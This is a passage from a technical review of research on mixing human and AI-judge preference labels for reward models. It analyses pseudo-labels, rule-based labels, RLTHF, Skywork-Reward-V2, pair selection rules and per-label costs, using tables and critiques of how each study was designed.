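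The label counts also leave out earlier training. PerSPL builds on a frozen reward model, Skywork V2, that ranked 64.5% of the Reddit pairs correctly without any labels from these users. PerSPL reached 70.7% with 100 pairs per user.

The source of the unlabeled responses also affected the gain. In a test with simulated users and 20% of the labels flipped, adding pseudo-labels gained 3.2 points when the same language models had written the labeled and unlabeled responses, but 0.7 points when different models had written the unlabeled ones.

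### Labels from simple rules

Pseudo-labels improve as people label more pairs, but labels from fixed rules barely do, so they are more like a poor judge's labels. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) wrote rules for choosing the better response, such as picking the longer one, the one with more numbers or the one with fewer offensive words. A statistical model combined the rules' votes into one label with a confidence value. The researchers trained reward models on a small set with its original labels, then added rule-based labels whose confidence was above various cutoffs.

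On HH-RLHF, whose original labels come from people, the results were as follows. The scores are F1 scores, a measure related to accuracy.

| Human-labeled pairs | Human labels only | Best mix with rule-based labels | All rule-based labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,448 (1%) | 53.1 | 54.1 | 51.7 |
| 2,895 (2%) | 53.8 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
| 7,236 (5%) | 56.1 | 56.0 | 51.6 |
| 14,472 (10%) | 59.5 | 57.7 | 52.1 |

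The 0.9-point gain with the two smallest sets had disappeared by 7,236 human labels. Even the small gains are doubtful, because Hauptvogel and colleagues picked the best of nine mixes on the same data they used for evaluation. Only five of the nine mixes beat human labels alone at 1%, and none did at 5% or 10%.

Adding all the rule-based labels lowered the score at every size, and the loss grew from 1.4 points to 7.4 as the human set grew. The rules agreed with people on only 53% of the pairs, so many nearly worthless labels diluted a few good ones. If the errors were random, the pool's effective size would again be the number of pairs times the square of the average label's sensitivity. By that measure, adding even a few rule-based labels does harm if more than 25% of them are wrong. At an error rate of 47%, 14,472 human labels pooled with 130,248 rule-based ones are worth only about 3,400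 human labels. Judging by the results for 2,895 human labels, dilution alone would therefore cut the score from 59.5 to roughly 54. The observed score was 52.1, lower than with 1,448 human labels alone, which suggests that systematic errors did further damage.

Confidence cutoffs did not solve the problem because the confidence values were badly calibrated. In the experiment with 7,236 human labels, almost half of the rule-based labels had a confidence above 0.9. If 90% of those had been correct, overall agreement with people would have been near 70%, even if the rest were no better than guesses.

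The rules worked better on other data. On two versions of UltraFeedback, they agreed with the original labels on 57% and 64% of pairs. As the share of original labels used rose from 2% to 10%, the best gain fell from 2.7 points to 0.4 on one version and from 3.2 to 1.9 on the other. GPT-4 supplied the original labels, so these results show how rules supplement an AI judge's labels rather than human labels.

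Hauptvogel and colleagues also added rule-labeled pairs with newly generated responses to 898 human-labeled pairs from MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots. The score rose from 71.2 to 78.2 in the best of 13 mixes and by 3.1 points on average. The test set had only 386 pairs, and scores differed by as much as 5 points between neighboring mixes. They also tested only one size of human-labeled set, so it is unclear whether the gain shrinks as that set grows.

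### Synthetic variants and judge labels

A developer can also enlarge a small human-labeled set without getting new labels from people or models. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, represent each response by the vector of numbers that a language model computes for it. A small neural network compresses the vector to 16 numbers, the method adds a little random noise, and the network expands the result into a new vector. Each new vector keeps the original response's label, preferred or rejected. The reward model then learns from both the original and new vectors. The new vectors discourage the reward model from scoring nearly identical responses very differently, but they add no information about what people want.

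In their main experiments, Tao and colleagues had their reward model pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt, then scored that response with a stronger reward model, which they treated as the standard of quality, rather than measuring accuracy or win rate. Using variants to expand the HH-RLHF training set fourfold raised the average score from 0.68 to 0.93 for 100 original pairs and from 1.43 to 1.96 for 1,000, so the gain roughly doubled. The paper's theory may explain this, because it guarantees that variants help only above a minimum number of original pairs. The larger training set continued to give higher scores up to 50,000 original pairs, the most they tested.

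The same paper includes a comparison with actual judge labels. Tao and colleagues kept 1,000 human-labeled pairs and added pairs of newly generated responses, which they labeled in four ways. One used a reward model trained on more than 100,000 pairs. In the other three, the model labeled its own responses by acting as a judge, by ranking them with its own reward scores, or by choosing the response to which it assigned a higher probability.

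| Source of added labels (HH-RLHF) | Human pairs only | 2× data | 4× data | 8× data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on over 100,000 pairs | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| Language model as judge | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.59 | 1.77 |
| Model's own reward scores | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.63 |
| Response probability | 1.49 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.32 |

With eight times the data, judge labels raised the score on Reddit summaries from 0.69 to 0.95, and labels from the well-trained reward model raised it to 1.23. The value of the added pairs depended on the source of their labels, and the worst labels did harm, as in the experiments with simple rules.

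The human share in these mixes falls from 100% to about 12%, but only because judge labels are added to the same 1,000 human labels. The results therefore show what judge labels add to a small human set, but cannot show where further human labels stop helping. None of these four preference studies varies the ratio of human to judge labels at a fixed dataset size. Banerjee and colleagues vary the mix of human and synthetic preference data, but at equal cost. RLTHF, a method for choosing which pairs people label, includes random selection as a comparison.

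## Does choosing which pairs people label move the saturation point?

When people relabel a random sample, most of the labels they check are already correct. Choosing the pairs can raise the share that needs correcting. If people make no errors and the judge had mislabeled a fraction m of the pairs they check, relabeling a share f of the dataset raises label accuracy from a to

a + fm.

Random selection gives m = 1 − a, and perfect selection gives m = 1. If the judge is right on 75% of pairs, relabeling 6% of them adds 1.5 points of label accuracy with random selection and 6 points with perfect selection. Perfect selection also creates a saturation point that random selection lacks, because no errors remain once f reaches 1 − a, which is 25% here.

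Selection can also reduce the human share needed to override a systematic error. In the earlier invented example of flipping thresholds, 5% of the pairs had a threshold of 0.2 and another 20% had a threshold of 0.6. A random sample spreads human labels evenly, so people would have to label 60% of the dataset to correct all of these pairs. If people labeled only the disputed kinds of pairs, they would need to label 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 13% of the dataset. But the developer would have to find the disputed pairs before people had labeled them, which is difficult.

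### How RLTHF looks for the judge's mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find likely mistakes. A reward model trained on judge labels picks up the patterns that most of the labels follow, so a label that contradicts its scores is suspect. The method usually runs on a random quarter of the dataset, called a shard, and proceeds in rounds:

1. A language model, GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini, labels every pair. Its prompt describes the task and the criteria for a good response.
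2. A reward model trains on these labels. For each pair, the method subtracts the score of the response labeled worse from the score of the response labeled better, then sorts the pairs from the largest difference to the smallest.
3. The method finds two points where the slope of this sorted curve changes sharply. Before the first, the "elbow", the differences are large and the judge labels are mostly right. After the second, the "knee", the differences are small or negative and the labels are least reliable.
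4. If the difference at the elbow is 3, the "reflection point" is where the difference reaches −3. Beyond it, the reward model contradicts the judge so strongly that the method reverses the judge's labels without asking anyone.
5. People label a batch of pairs, starting from the reflection point.
6. The next training set combines the human labels, each repeated four times, with judge labels from the more reliable part of the curve. A "back-off ratio" sets how far before the knee that part ends. More back-off removes more wrong labels, but also more of the difficult pairs.
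7. A new reward model trains on this set and scores the whole shard, and the next round begins.

After the last round, the reward model labels the full dataset, and a policy trains on those labels with DPO.

This procedure handles scattered errors better than consistent ones. If the judge always favors long answers, the reward model will learn to favor them too, and the wrong labels will appear among the pairs with large positive differences. As a partial safeguard, people check a small sample of these apparently easy pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. If they often disagree with the labels, the developer revises the judge's prompt. Xu and colleagues did not encounter such a case. On HH-RLHF, the judge's labels became less accurate toward the right end of the curve, as the method requires.

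### Accuracy by round

One RLTHF experiment can be read as a dose–response curve. GPT-4o mini supplied the judge labels, and in each round people labeled another 4% of the shard, or 1% of the full dataset. The table shows reward model accuracy on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. "Selection only" leaves out the repetition of human labels and the back-off. "No human labels" runs the same rounds without asking people to label anything.

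| Round (human share of the shard) | HH-RLHF, full method | HH-RLHF, selection only | HH-RLHF, no human labels | TL;DR, full method | TL;DR, selection only | TL;DR, no human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 1 (4%) | 79.9% | 75.1% | 75.1% | 78.1% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| 2 (8%) | 82.7% | 76.0% | 74.8% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| 3 (12%) | 84.7% | 75.3% | 73.5% | 82.5% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
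| 4 (16%) | 87.6% | 75.0% | 74.8% | 83.3% | 74.7% | 75.4% |
| 5 (20%) | 87.7% | 75.8% | 75.7% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 75.2% |

With the full method, the first round added 4.9 points on HH-RLHF and 3.4 on TL;DR, while the fifth added only 0.1 and 0.4. Gains appear to saturate at a human share of 16% to 20% of the shard, but the back-off setting may have caused the flattening. The experiment kept the back-off ratio at 60% throughout, while the method's default lowers it to 40% in the fourth round and 20% in the fifth. Xu and colleagues found that a high ratio helps at first but slows improvement in later rounds, when the labels are cleaner and the reward model can learn more from difficult pairs.

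Another of their results suggests that the curve had further to rise. With human labels on 10% of the data, runs that started from GPT-4o mini and from GPT-4o ended within 0.4 points of each other. On TL;DR, the GPT-4o run had already reached 88.0% with human labels on 7% of the data. Unless its accuracy then fell, the GPT-4o mini run must have ended well above the 83.7% in the table.

The "selection only" results are harder to explain. People labeled a fifth of the shard, made up of pairs the method chose because the judge was likely to get them wrong. If half of those judge labels were wrong, correcting them made the shard's labels 10 points more accurate. Yet the reward model's final score was only 0.1 points higher than that of the run without human labels on HH-RLHF and 0.8 points higher on TL;DR. The runs without human labels varied by up to 2.2 points between rounds, so both gains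 could be noise.

The threshold calculation offers a possible explanation. Human labels on a few pairs do not change the learned preference if judge labels on similar pairs outnumber them. Repeating each human label four times raises its weight. If all other judge labels stay in the training set, a human share f acts like a share of

4f / (1 + 3f),

which is 14% when f is 4% and 50% when f is 20%. Back-off raises the share further by removing judge labels. When Xu and colleagues kept the back-off but did not repeat the human labels, accuracy rose more slowly in the early rounds and faster in the later ones. Back-off therefore probably contributed more than repetition to the final accuracy.

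Labeling in rounds also helped. By the fourth round, accuracy was up to 4.2% higher than when people labeled the same number of pairs in one batch. Splitting the labels into batches of 4% rather than 8% made no clear difference.

### The 6% result and the random comparison

In the main experiment, with GPT-4o as the judge, RLTHF raised reward model accuracy on HH-RLHF from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs. On TL;DR, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. These reward models then relabeled the full datasets, and new reward models trained on the results reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

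The 6% and 7% are shares of the full datasets. People labeled 24% of the HH-RLHF shard and 28% of the TL;DR shard, and the reward models trained only on the shards. GPT-4o had mislabeled about 25% and 21% of the pairs, so people labeled roughly as many pairs as there were errors. That is close to the saturation point for perfect selection, although some of the pairs they labeled must have been correct already.

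The human-labeled percentage of the full dataset also depends on how many pairs the reward model labels at the end. If the dataset had been twice as large and the shard the same size, the same number of human labels would have been 3% of it. The number of human labels, about 9,700 for HH-RLHF and 6,500 for TL;DR, is a better measure of the labeling effort. Shards of a half and a quarter gave higher accuracy than the full dataset for the same number of human labels, while a shard of an eighth seemed to limit how high accuracy could go.

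For comparison, Xu and colleagues had people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs and kept the judge's labels on the rest. At 6% human labels, RLTHF improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as random selection did on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. Random selection therefore gained about 0.9 points on HH-RLHF and less than 2 on TL;DR. Random relabeling would improve the labels themselves by 1.5 points or less, which is close to these gains.

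This comparison doesn't show that the choice of pairs caused the whole difference, because the random baseline, as described, had no repetition, back-off or final relabeling by a reward model. RLTHF's selection gained almost nothing without repetition and back-off, so randomly chosen pairs might have done much better with them. Testing this would require giving randomly chosen human labels the same treatment as the selected ones.

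### What counted as a human label

Xu and colleagues used a reward model to alter some of the "human" labels in these experiments. They first trained the model on all the original human labels, then reversed the label wherever the model gave a higher score to the response people had rejected. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, and every experiment used the resulting labels as the ground truth.

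Their reason was that both datasets contain many annotation errors, which are hard to separate from the difficult pairs that RLTHF sends to people. An annotator's mistake on such a pair would carry over into later rounds. They thought this would penalize RLTHF unfairly, because the errors came partly from the heavy workload of labeling a full dataset, which RLTHF is meant to reduce.

After this step, every label agrees with the ranking of a reward model trained on all the human labels. The 9,700 labels counted as purchased for HH-RLHF therefore depend on 161,000 original ones. A developer who paid for 9,700 new labels would get single human judgments with none of the noise removed.

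The altered labels probably make saturation come earlier in three ways:

- They contain no random disagreement. People agree on only about three quarters of preference pairs, so an accuracy near 90% would be implausible against the original labels.
- They treat people as unanimous on every pair, which lowers the flipping thresholds.
- A reward model produced the ranking, so another reward model can probably learn it. Human preferences may include distinctions that a reward model cannot represent.

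Altering the labels also changes the judge's measured accuracy. The alteration reversed 25% of the original HH-RLHF labels and 20% of the TL;DR labels, so the original labels agree with the altered ones on 75% and 80% of pairs. GPT-4o agrees with the altered labels on 74.7% and 78.8%. By this standard, the original annotators were hardly more accurate than the judge, so using their labels on a random sample would have barely changed label accuracy. Selecting pairs would help only if annotators were more accurate than the judge on those pairs, but according to Xu and colleagues, annotators' errors tend to be among the difficult pairs.

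### How much gap is left to recover

The policy results show the effect of the altered labels more directly. The table gives win rates against the model before DPO training, as evaluated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o supplied the judge labels.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Judge labels plus randomly selected human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
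| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, altered | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

With the altered labels, all-human training beat judge-only training by 6.5 points on HH-RLHF and 1.0 on TL;DR. With the original labels, the gaps were 1.8 and 0.2 points. Each win rate comes from about 4,000 test prompts, so the difference between two win rates is uncertain by about 2.2 points either way, not counting variation between training runs. The original human labels were therefore not detectably better than the judge's on either dataset.

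These gaps are too small for the recovered gap to mean much. On HH-RLHF, RLTHF's recovered gap is 1.4 with the altered labels as the upper end and 4.9 with the original labels. On TL;DR, the corresponding values are 3.1 and 15.5.

A weaker judge leaves more room for improvement. With GPT-4o mini as the judge on TL;DR, training on the judge's labels alone gave a win rate of 56.4%, which is 3.0 points below training on the original human labels and 3.8 below training on the altered ones. Adding randomly selected human labels raised the win rate to 57.5%, and RLTHF raised it to 62.4%. This is the better test of RLTHF on TL;DR because the judge was clearly worse than the human labels, but the run with randomly selected labels still lacked the other parts of RLTHF.

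With GPT-4o as the judge, RLTHF also beat training on all the altered human labels, by 2.4 points on HH-RLHF and 2.1 on TL;DR, both close to the smallest difference the test can detect. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noise in human data, which back-off filters out. But the altered labels had already been cleaned in a similar way, so the explanation would fit the original labels better.

They defend the alteration on the grounds that training on the altered labels gave higher win rates than training on the original ones. The difference was 4.7 points on HH-RLHF and 0.8 on TL;DR, where it is within the noise. The evaluator was a language model, Claude, so this is evidence that the altered labels lead to responses that Claude rates higher, but it does not establish that people would prefer them too.

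### Human labels that steer the judge

RLTHF replaces some of the judge's labels with human ones. Human labels can instead improve the judge, so that each one can affect many pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took this approach to build a training set of 26 million preference pairs from 40 million public ones.

In each of the first stage's eight rounds, the researchers train a reward model on pairs labeled by language models and test it on pairs labeled by people. For each human-labeled pair that the reward model ranks wrongly, they retrieve up to eight similar pairs from an unverified pool. If it ranks a pair correctly but without much confidence, they retrieve fewer. For example, they retrieve one if it gives the better response a probability of 0.9. Several language models then label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples,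 and the researchers combine their labels. The human labels thus determine both which pairs the language models label and which examples are in their prompts.

The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. One of its two filters checks the public datasets' original labels against a "gold" reward model trained only on the human-verified pairs. A pair passes if its label agrees with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

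People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, or less than 2% of the final training set. The true share may be below 0.5%, because the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Relabeling a random 0.5% of a dataset whose labels are 75% accurate would improve label accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

Steering the judge had a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues relabeled the human-verified pairs in several ways and measured how well the new labels agreed with the verified ones.

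| Source of the new labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models plus human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Language models plus human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The annotators who produced the verified labels followed written guidelines for each pair and could consult search engines and language models, but made the final decision themselves. Agreement with their labels therefore favors methods that use the same guidelines and tools. People without language-model tools matched the verified labels on only 81% of objective pairs, so these labels are "human" in a different sense from those in HH-RLHF.

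How annotators labeled the pairs also affected the reward model's score. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across benchmarks and added three kinds of human-curated data. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also saw machine-written notes on the task and on what a good response should contain, and by 3.2 when they followed the full procedure with external tools. Each version used a different subset of pairs, and the choice of subset alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real.

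In a separate first-round test, filtering new data with language models alone added only 0.1 points. Human curation produced the largest improvement. Giving the language models similar human-labeled examples added 0.9 points over labeling without those examples.

A longer comparison removed human guidance from all eight rounds. The scores below are benchmark averages for reward models trained on the accepted pairs and on the rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

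| Round | With human guidance | Without human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 77.0 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| 4 | 79.0 | 72.0 |
| 6 | 82.2 | 73.2 |
| 8 | 83.0 | 74.5 |

The gap grew from 2.5 points to 8.5. This gap may understate the value of human labels, because the version without guidance reused the pool of pairs and reward models from the human-guided process. Without the reversed pairs, the final gap was only 4.8 points (79.0 to 74.2).

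The steered version was still improving in the later rounds, gaining 3 points in the fifth alone. But each round added both human and judge labels, so we cannot tell from the results where more human labels would stop helping. The experiment does show that human labels can have a large effect when they also change what the judge does, which the calculations for pooled training exclude. The comparison covered only the first stage, which collected about 1 million pairs, so 80,000 to 120,000 human labels would be roughly 8% to 12% of the total.

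### Other ways of choosing pairs

Active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to label, offers other selection rules. A common one selects the pairs on which the current model's predictions are least certain. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) develops a rule of this kind for human labeling, and a second method with a guarantee on how many labels a given problem requires. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats choosing examples and dividing a labeling budget as one problem, with preference labels as a middle option between pseudo-labels and costly exact labels.

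A model's uncertainty can be a poor guide to which pairs people should label. A model may be uncertain because it has too little data or because the two responses are about equally good. In the second case, people will be divided too, so a single human label provides little reliable information.

Du and colleagues compared several selection rules on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Each run had 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and the rules determined which pairs the judge labeled. Their own rule selects pairs that reveal human preferences rather than the judge's bias, and prioritizes differences that would change the policy. The policy error in the table is the distance from a policy based on a separate set of human preferences.

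| Selection rule | Policy error (× 1,000) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Du and colleagues' rule | 1.99 | 58.27% |
| No judge labels, human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than choosing at random on both measures. The new rule cut the policy error by 59% compared with random selection but raised accuracy by only 0.05 points, so an experiment that measured accuracy alone would have found almost no benefit. The new rule also relied on 8,575 earlier pairs with both human and judge labels to learn how the judges differ from people. The human budgets above do not include these pairs.

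The same ranking of selection rules may not hold when people label the chosen pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares rules by the reward models and DPO policies they produce, but it also uses a language model instead of human annotators. A rule that works well with a consistent judge may send people the pairs they disagree on most.

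## What does the curve look like when the budget is fixed?

With a fixed budget, buying more human labels means buying fewer judge labels. Which is the better purchase depends on the price ratio and the kind of mistakes the judge makes. If the judge makes random errors at rate e, a human label is worth 1/(1 − 2e)² judge labels on pairs that divide people almost evenly. When a human label costs 130 times as much as a judge label, human labels are the better purchase only if e is above 45.6%, which means the judge is barely better than a coin flip. On pairs where 90% of people agree, the break-even error rate is about 43%.

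At such prices, the judge's random errors therefore rarely justify buying human labels, as long as there are more pairs for the judge to label. Its systematic errors can justify them, because additional judge labels repeat those errors. We expect results from judge-labeled data to rise early and level off at a point set by the judge's biases, while results from human-labeled data rise later but reach a higher level.

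### What labels cost

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4 label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. Later estimates for machine labels are much lower, while human prices vary widely. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports ¥6.3 for three people to label one pair, and ¥0.32 for GPT-3.5 to label nine responses to a prompt, which form 36 pairs. *Balancing the Budget* (2025), a study of how to divide money between supervised and preference data, gives $0.50 to $1.00 per human-labeled example and $0.001 to $0.01 per machine-labeled one. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), on hate speech in TikTok comments, reports $0.083 per label from workers on Prolific and about $0.001 from GPT-5.2.

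| Source | Human label | Machine label | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 | ¥0.009 | 700 |
| *Balancing the Budget* | $0.50–$1.00 | $0.001–$0.01 | 50–1,000 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.083 | $0.001 | 80 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 130 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summarization | $1.30 | $0.0194 | 67 |

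Human labels vary in price partly because some take longer than others. At Prolific's rate of £9 an hour, $0.083 pays for about 25 seconds, enough to read a short comment. Liu and colleagues estimate $0.10 to $0.70 per preference pair, and their annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each.

When human labels cost this much more than model labels, the average cost per example in a mixed dataset is roughly the human share times the price of a human label. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024), people label 15% of the data at $0.67 per example and a reward model labels the rest, so the average is about $0.10 per example.

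The $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues use is uncertain. It comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), for which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers to collect 38,961 conversations. That is $1.54 per conversation, or about $1.33 for each of the roughly 45,000 examples in the released dataset. But a conversation can contain several labels, because workers chose between two responses after each turn and most conversations had one to four turns. The price per preference pair could therefore be as low as $0.33, and part of that paid workers to write messages meant to provoke harmful answers. On the other hand, Ganguli and colleagues say that engineering and computing raised their total cost at least tenfold. Banerjee and colleagues leave out engineering costs for both kinds of data.

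The synthetic price depends on the number of votes per pair. Taking 32 votes accounts for 98.5% of the cost of the helpfulness data. A single vote would usually give the same label and cut the price to roughly $0.0005 per pair, making the ratio about 2,800 to 1.

### One source at a time

Banerjee and colleagues ran the only experiment found for this report that compares human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They started from three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), which were trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They fine-tuned each model to imitate the chosen response in each pair, then applied DPO to the pairs. Both stages used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Win rates are averages over two runs.

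Budgets ranged from $100 to $1,000 for each source, with an additional $13,000 budget for human data. A budget of $1,000 buys 769 human pairs. The same amount buys 98,000 synthetic pairs for helpfulness or 51,500 for summarization.

Synthetic data brought most of its helpfulness gains within the first few hundred dollars. The win rate then leveled off for Llama and Qwen and fell for Olmo, from 0.876 to 0.794 at $1,000. Meanwhile, the share of Olmo's responses that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. If the additional incomplete responses all lost, and would otherwise have won as often as the rest, they would lower the win rate by about 10 points, more than the entire decline. The decline may therefore reflect incomplete responses rather than a poorer fit to human preferences. Banerjee and colleagues suggest tracking these responses as an easily measured warning that a model needs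 a full evaluation.

Models trained on HelpSteer3, the better human source, stayed close to their untrained baselines up to $1,000. With 10,000 pairs, at $13,000, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. Banerjee and colleagues' claim that human data never wins at matched cost covers only budgets up to $1,000, the range in which they trained on both sources. If synthetic results stay flat above $1,000, human data is the better purchase at $13,000 for Llama and Qwen. The crossover could lie anywhere between 769 and 10,000 human pairs, because the study tested no helpfulness dataset in that range.

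On summarization, human data did not catch up with synthetic data at any budget. Synthetic data would probably have kept its lead even at equal prices. Most of its gain came within the first $100, or about 5,200 pairs, while models trained on 10,000 human pairs stayed below the best synthetic result.

Qwen could already summarize before training, and a little human data made it worse.

| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summarization |
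|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | $100 | 0.33 |
| 153 | $200 | 0.23 |
| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 307 | $400 | 0.21 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
| 8,000 | $10,400 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 0.52 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

Qwen needed about 6,000 pairs to return to its starting point. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set damages an existing ability before there is enough data to improve on it. The other two models had almost no summarization ability to lose, and their win rates stayed near zero up to $1,000. The last step in the table, from 0.52 to 0.53, is within the test's error, so we can't yet say that Qwen's curve has leveled off.

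### A human source that did worse than no training

The second human source for helpfulness, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), left every model below its untrained baseline. In SHP, one Reddit comment counts as better than another if it has a higher score despite appearing later. Banerjee and colleagues offer three explanations. Reddit scores reflect humor and visibility as well as helpfulness. The responses are forum comments, so imitating them moves the model away from an assistant's style. And SHP-trained models produced responses of especially variable length, which suggests an inconsistent training target.

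They tried to clean the data by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, one pair per post, and pairs in which one score was more than twice the other. This did not close the gap to HelpSteer3 for any model, and they conclude that the preference signal is probably at fault. But the cleaned data still consists of forum comments, and the first stage of training imitates the chosen ones, so the poor results could come from bad labels or from unsuitable text. Having the judge relabel the same comments would test this. If the models still did badly, the text would be the more likely cause.

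### Mixtures at $13,000

Banerjee and colleagues also divided a $13,000 budget between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. If α is the share of money for human data and k is the price ratio, the human share of the pairs is

α / (α + (1 − α)k).

| Human/synthetic split of the money | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Human share, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarization | Human share, summarization |
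|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 9,500 | 63,700 | 13% | 33,500 | 22% |
| 96/4 | 9,600 | 51,000 | 16% | 26,800 | 26% |
| 98/2 | 9,800 | 25,500 | 28% | 13,400 | 42% |
| 99/1 | 9,900 | 12,700 | 44% | 6,700 | 60% |

As the human share of the helpfulness data rises from 13% to 44%, the dataset shrinks from about 73,000 pairs to 22,600. The number of human pairs stays near 10,000, while the number of synthetic pairs falls by a factor of about five. The experiment therefore mostly measures the effect of adding more or less synthetic data to a similar number of human pairs. It doesn't measure the effect of replacing synthetic pairs with human ones, and it provides little evidence about the value of additional human labels.

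Mixtures nearly always did worse than the better single source, and in several cases they did worse than both. On summarization, Llama's mixtures scored between 0.52 and 0.56, compared with 0.59 for human data alone and 0.72 for the best synthetic run. Qwen came closest to an exception on helpfulness, where the better of its two runs slightly exceeded the best human-only result at two splits, but the average did not.

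The comparison slightly favors single sources, because the synthetic figure is the best result from five budgets. That run cost at most $1,000. A developer who had already bought the synthetic data for Llama would have spent another $12,000 or more on human data and lost at least 16 points.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that mixing dilutes the better source, but simple dilution does not fit the summarization result well. At the 95/5 split, synthetic pairs outnumber human ones by more than three to one, so a model that treated all pairs alike should have scored closer to the synthetic-only result. Llama instead scored near the human-only result. This may be because the test posts are real Reddit posts, like those in the human data, while a language model wrote the synthetic posts. A model that can tell the two apart could apply what it learned from people to the real posts, which might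 also explain Ashok and May's steep early gains. The mixed summarization model's responses also averaged only 37 tokens, compared with 92 for synthetic data alone and 213 for human data alone.

### Differences other than the labels

The two sources also differ in their text, so even the single-source curves do not isolate the effect of using human rather than judge labels. One could measure that effect by having the judge relabel the 10,000 HelpSteer3 pairs and training a model on each version. The judge's labels would cost about $200 at Banerjee and colleagues' token prices.

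Other features of the design probably favor synthetic data, especially on summarization:

- The reference summaries in the test come from the same dataset as the human training data, which dates from 2020. A model that imitated them perfectly would win about half the time. Qwen's 0.53 is close to that, so the age of the human data may limit the score more than its labels do.
- The judge that labeled the synthetic summaries and the evaluator that scored the final ones had prompts with the same opening question and similar criteria. Synthetic labels therefore teach something close to what the test rewards. The two authors who checked the evaluator agreed with each other on only 60% of summary comparisons, so it is unclear how well those criteria match what people want.
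- The evaluator's instructions penalize long summaries, and models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter ones. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the short responses make length an unlikely explanation for the synthetic advantage. On summarization, brevity could just as well have helped.

The synthetic helpfulness data also resembles its test set. Banerjee and colleagues modeled its conversations on HH-RLHF, matched their lengths to it, and took the test prompts from the same dataset. The average HelpSteer3 example is almost six times as long. Training on HH-RLHF itself would show how much this resemblance matters, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this was done. In the main text, HH-RLHF is a training source that did worse than HelpSteer3 but better than SHP. According to the appendix, HH-RLHF served only for evaluation and as a template. Until Banerjee and colleagues resolve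 this contradiction, the reported result is weak evidence that resembling the test set is not enough.

The training settings also put small human datasets at a disadvantage. Every configuration makes two passes through its data in batches of 16, so 76 human pairs give about 10 updates in each stage, while $100 of synthetic helpfulness data gives about 1,200. More passes might have helped the human-trained models at low budgets. Qwen's early decline shows that even 30 updates can change a model's behavior considerably, but not that so few are enough for it to learn the task.

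The price of human labels matters less than these differences. Banerjee and colleagues redrew the curves for prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and reached the same conclusions. That range is narrow given the uncertainty about what a conversation contains. But even at $0.33 per pair, 10,000 human pairs would cost $3,300, more than three times the largest synthetic budget. They would cost $1,000 only if the price fell to about $0.10 per pair. At Prolific's rate, $0.10 pays for 30 seconds of work, too little to read an average HelpSteer3 example of about 1,000 tokens. On summarization, no price would change the order of the two sources at the dataset sizes Banerjee and colleagues tested.

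### Budgets at which mixing might help

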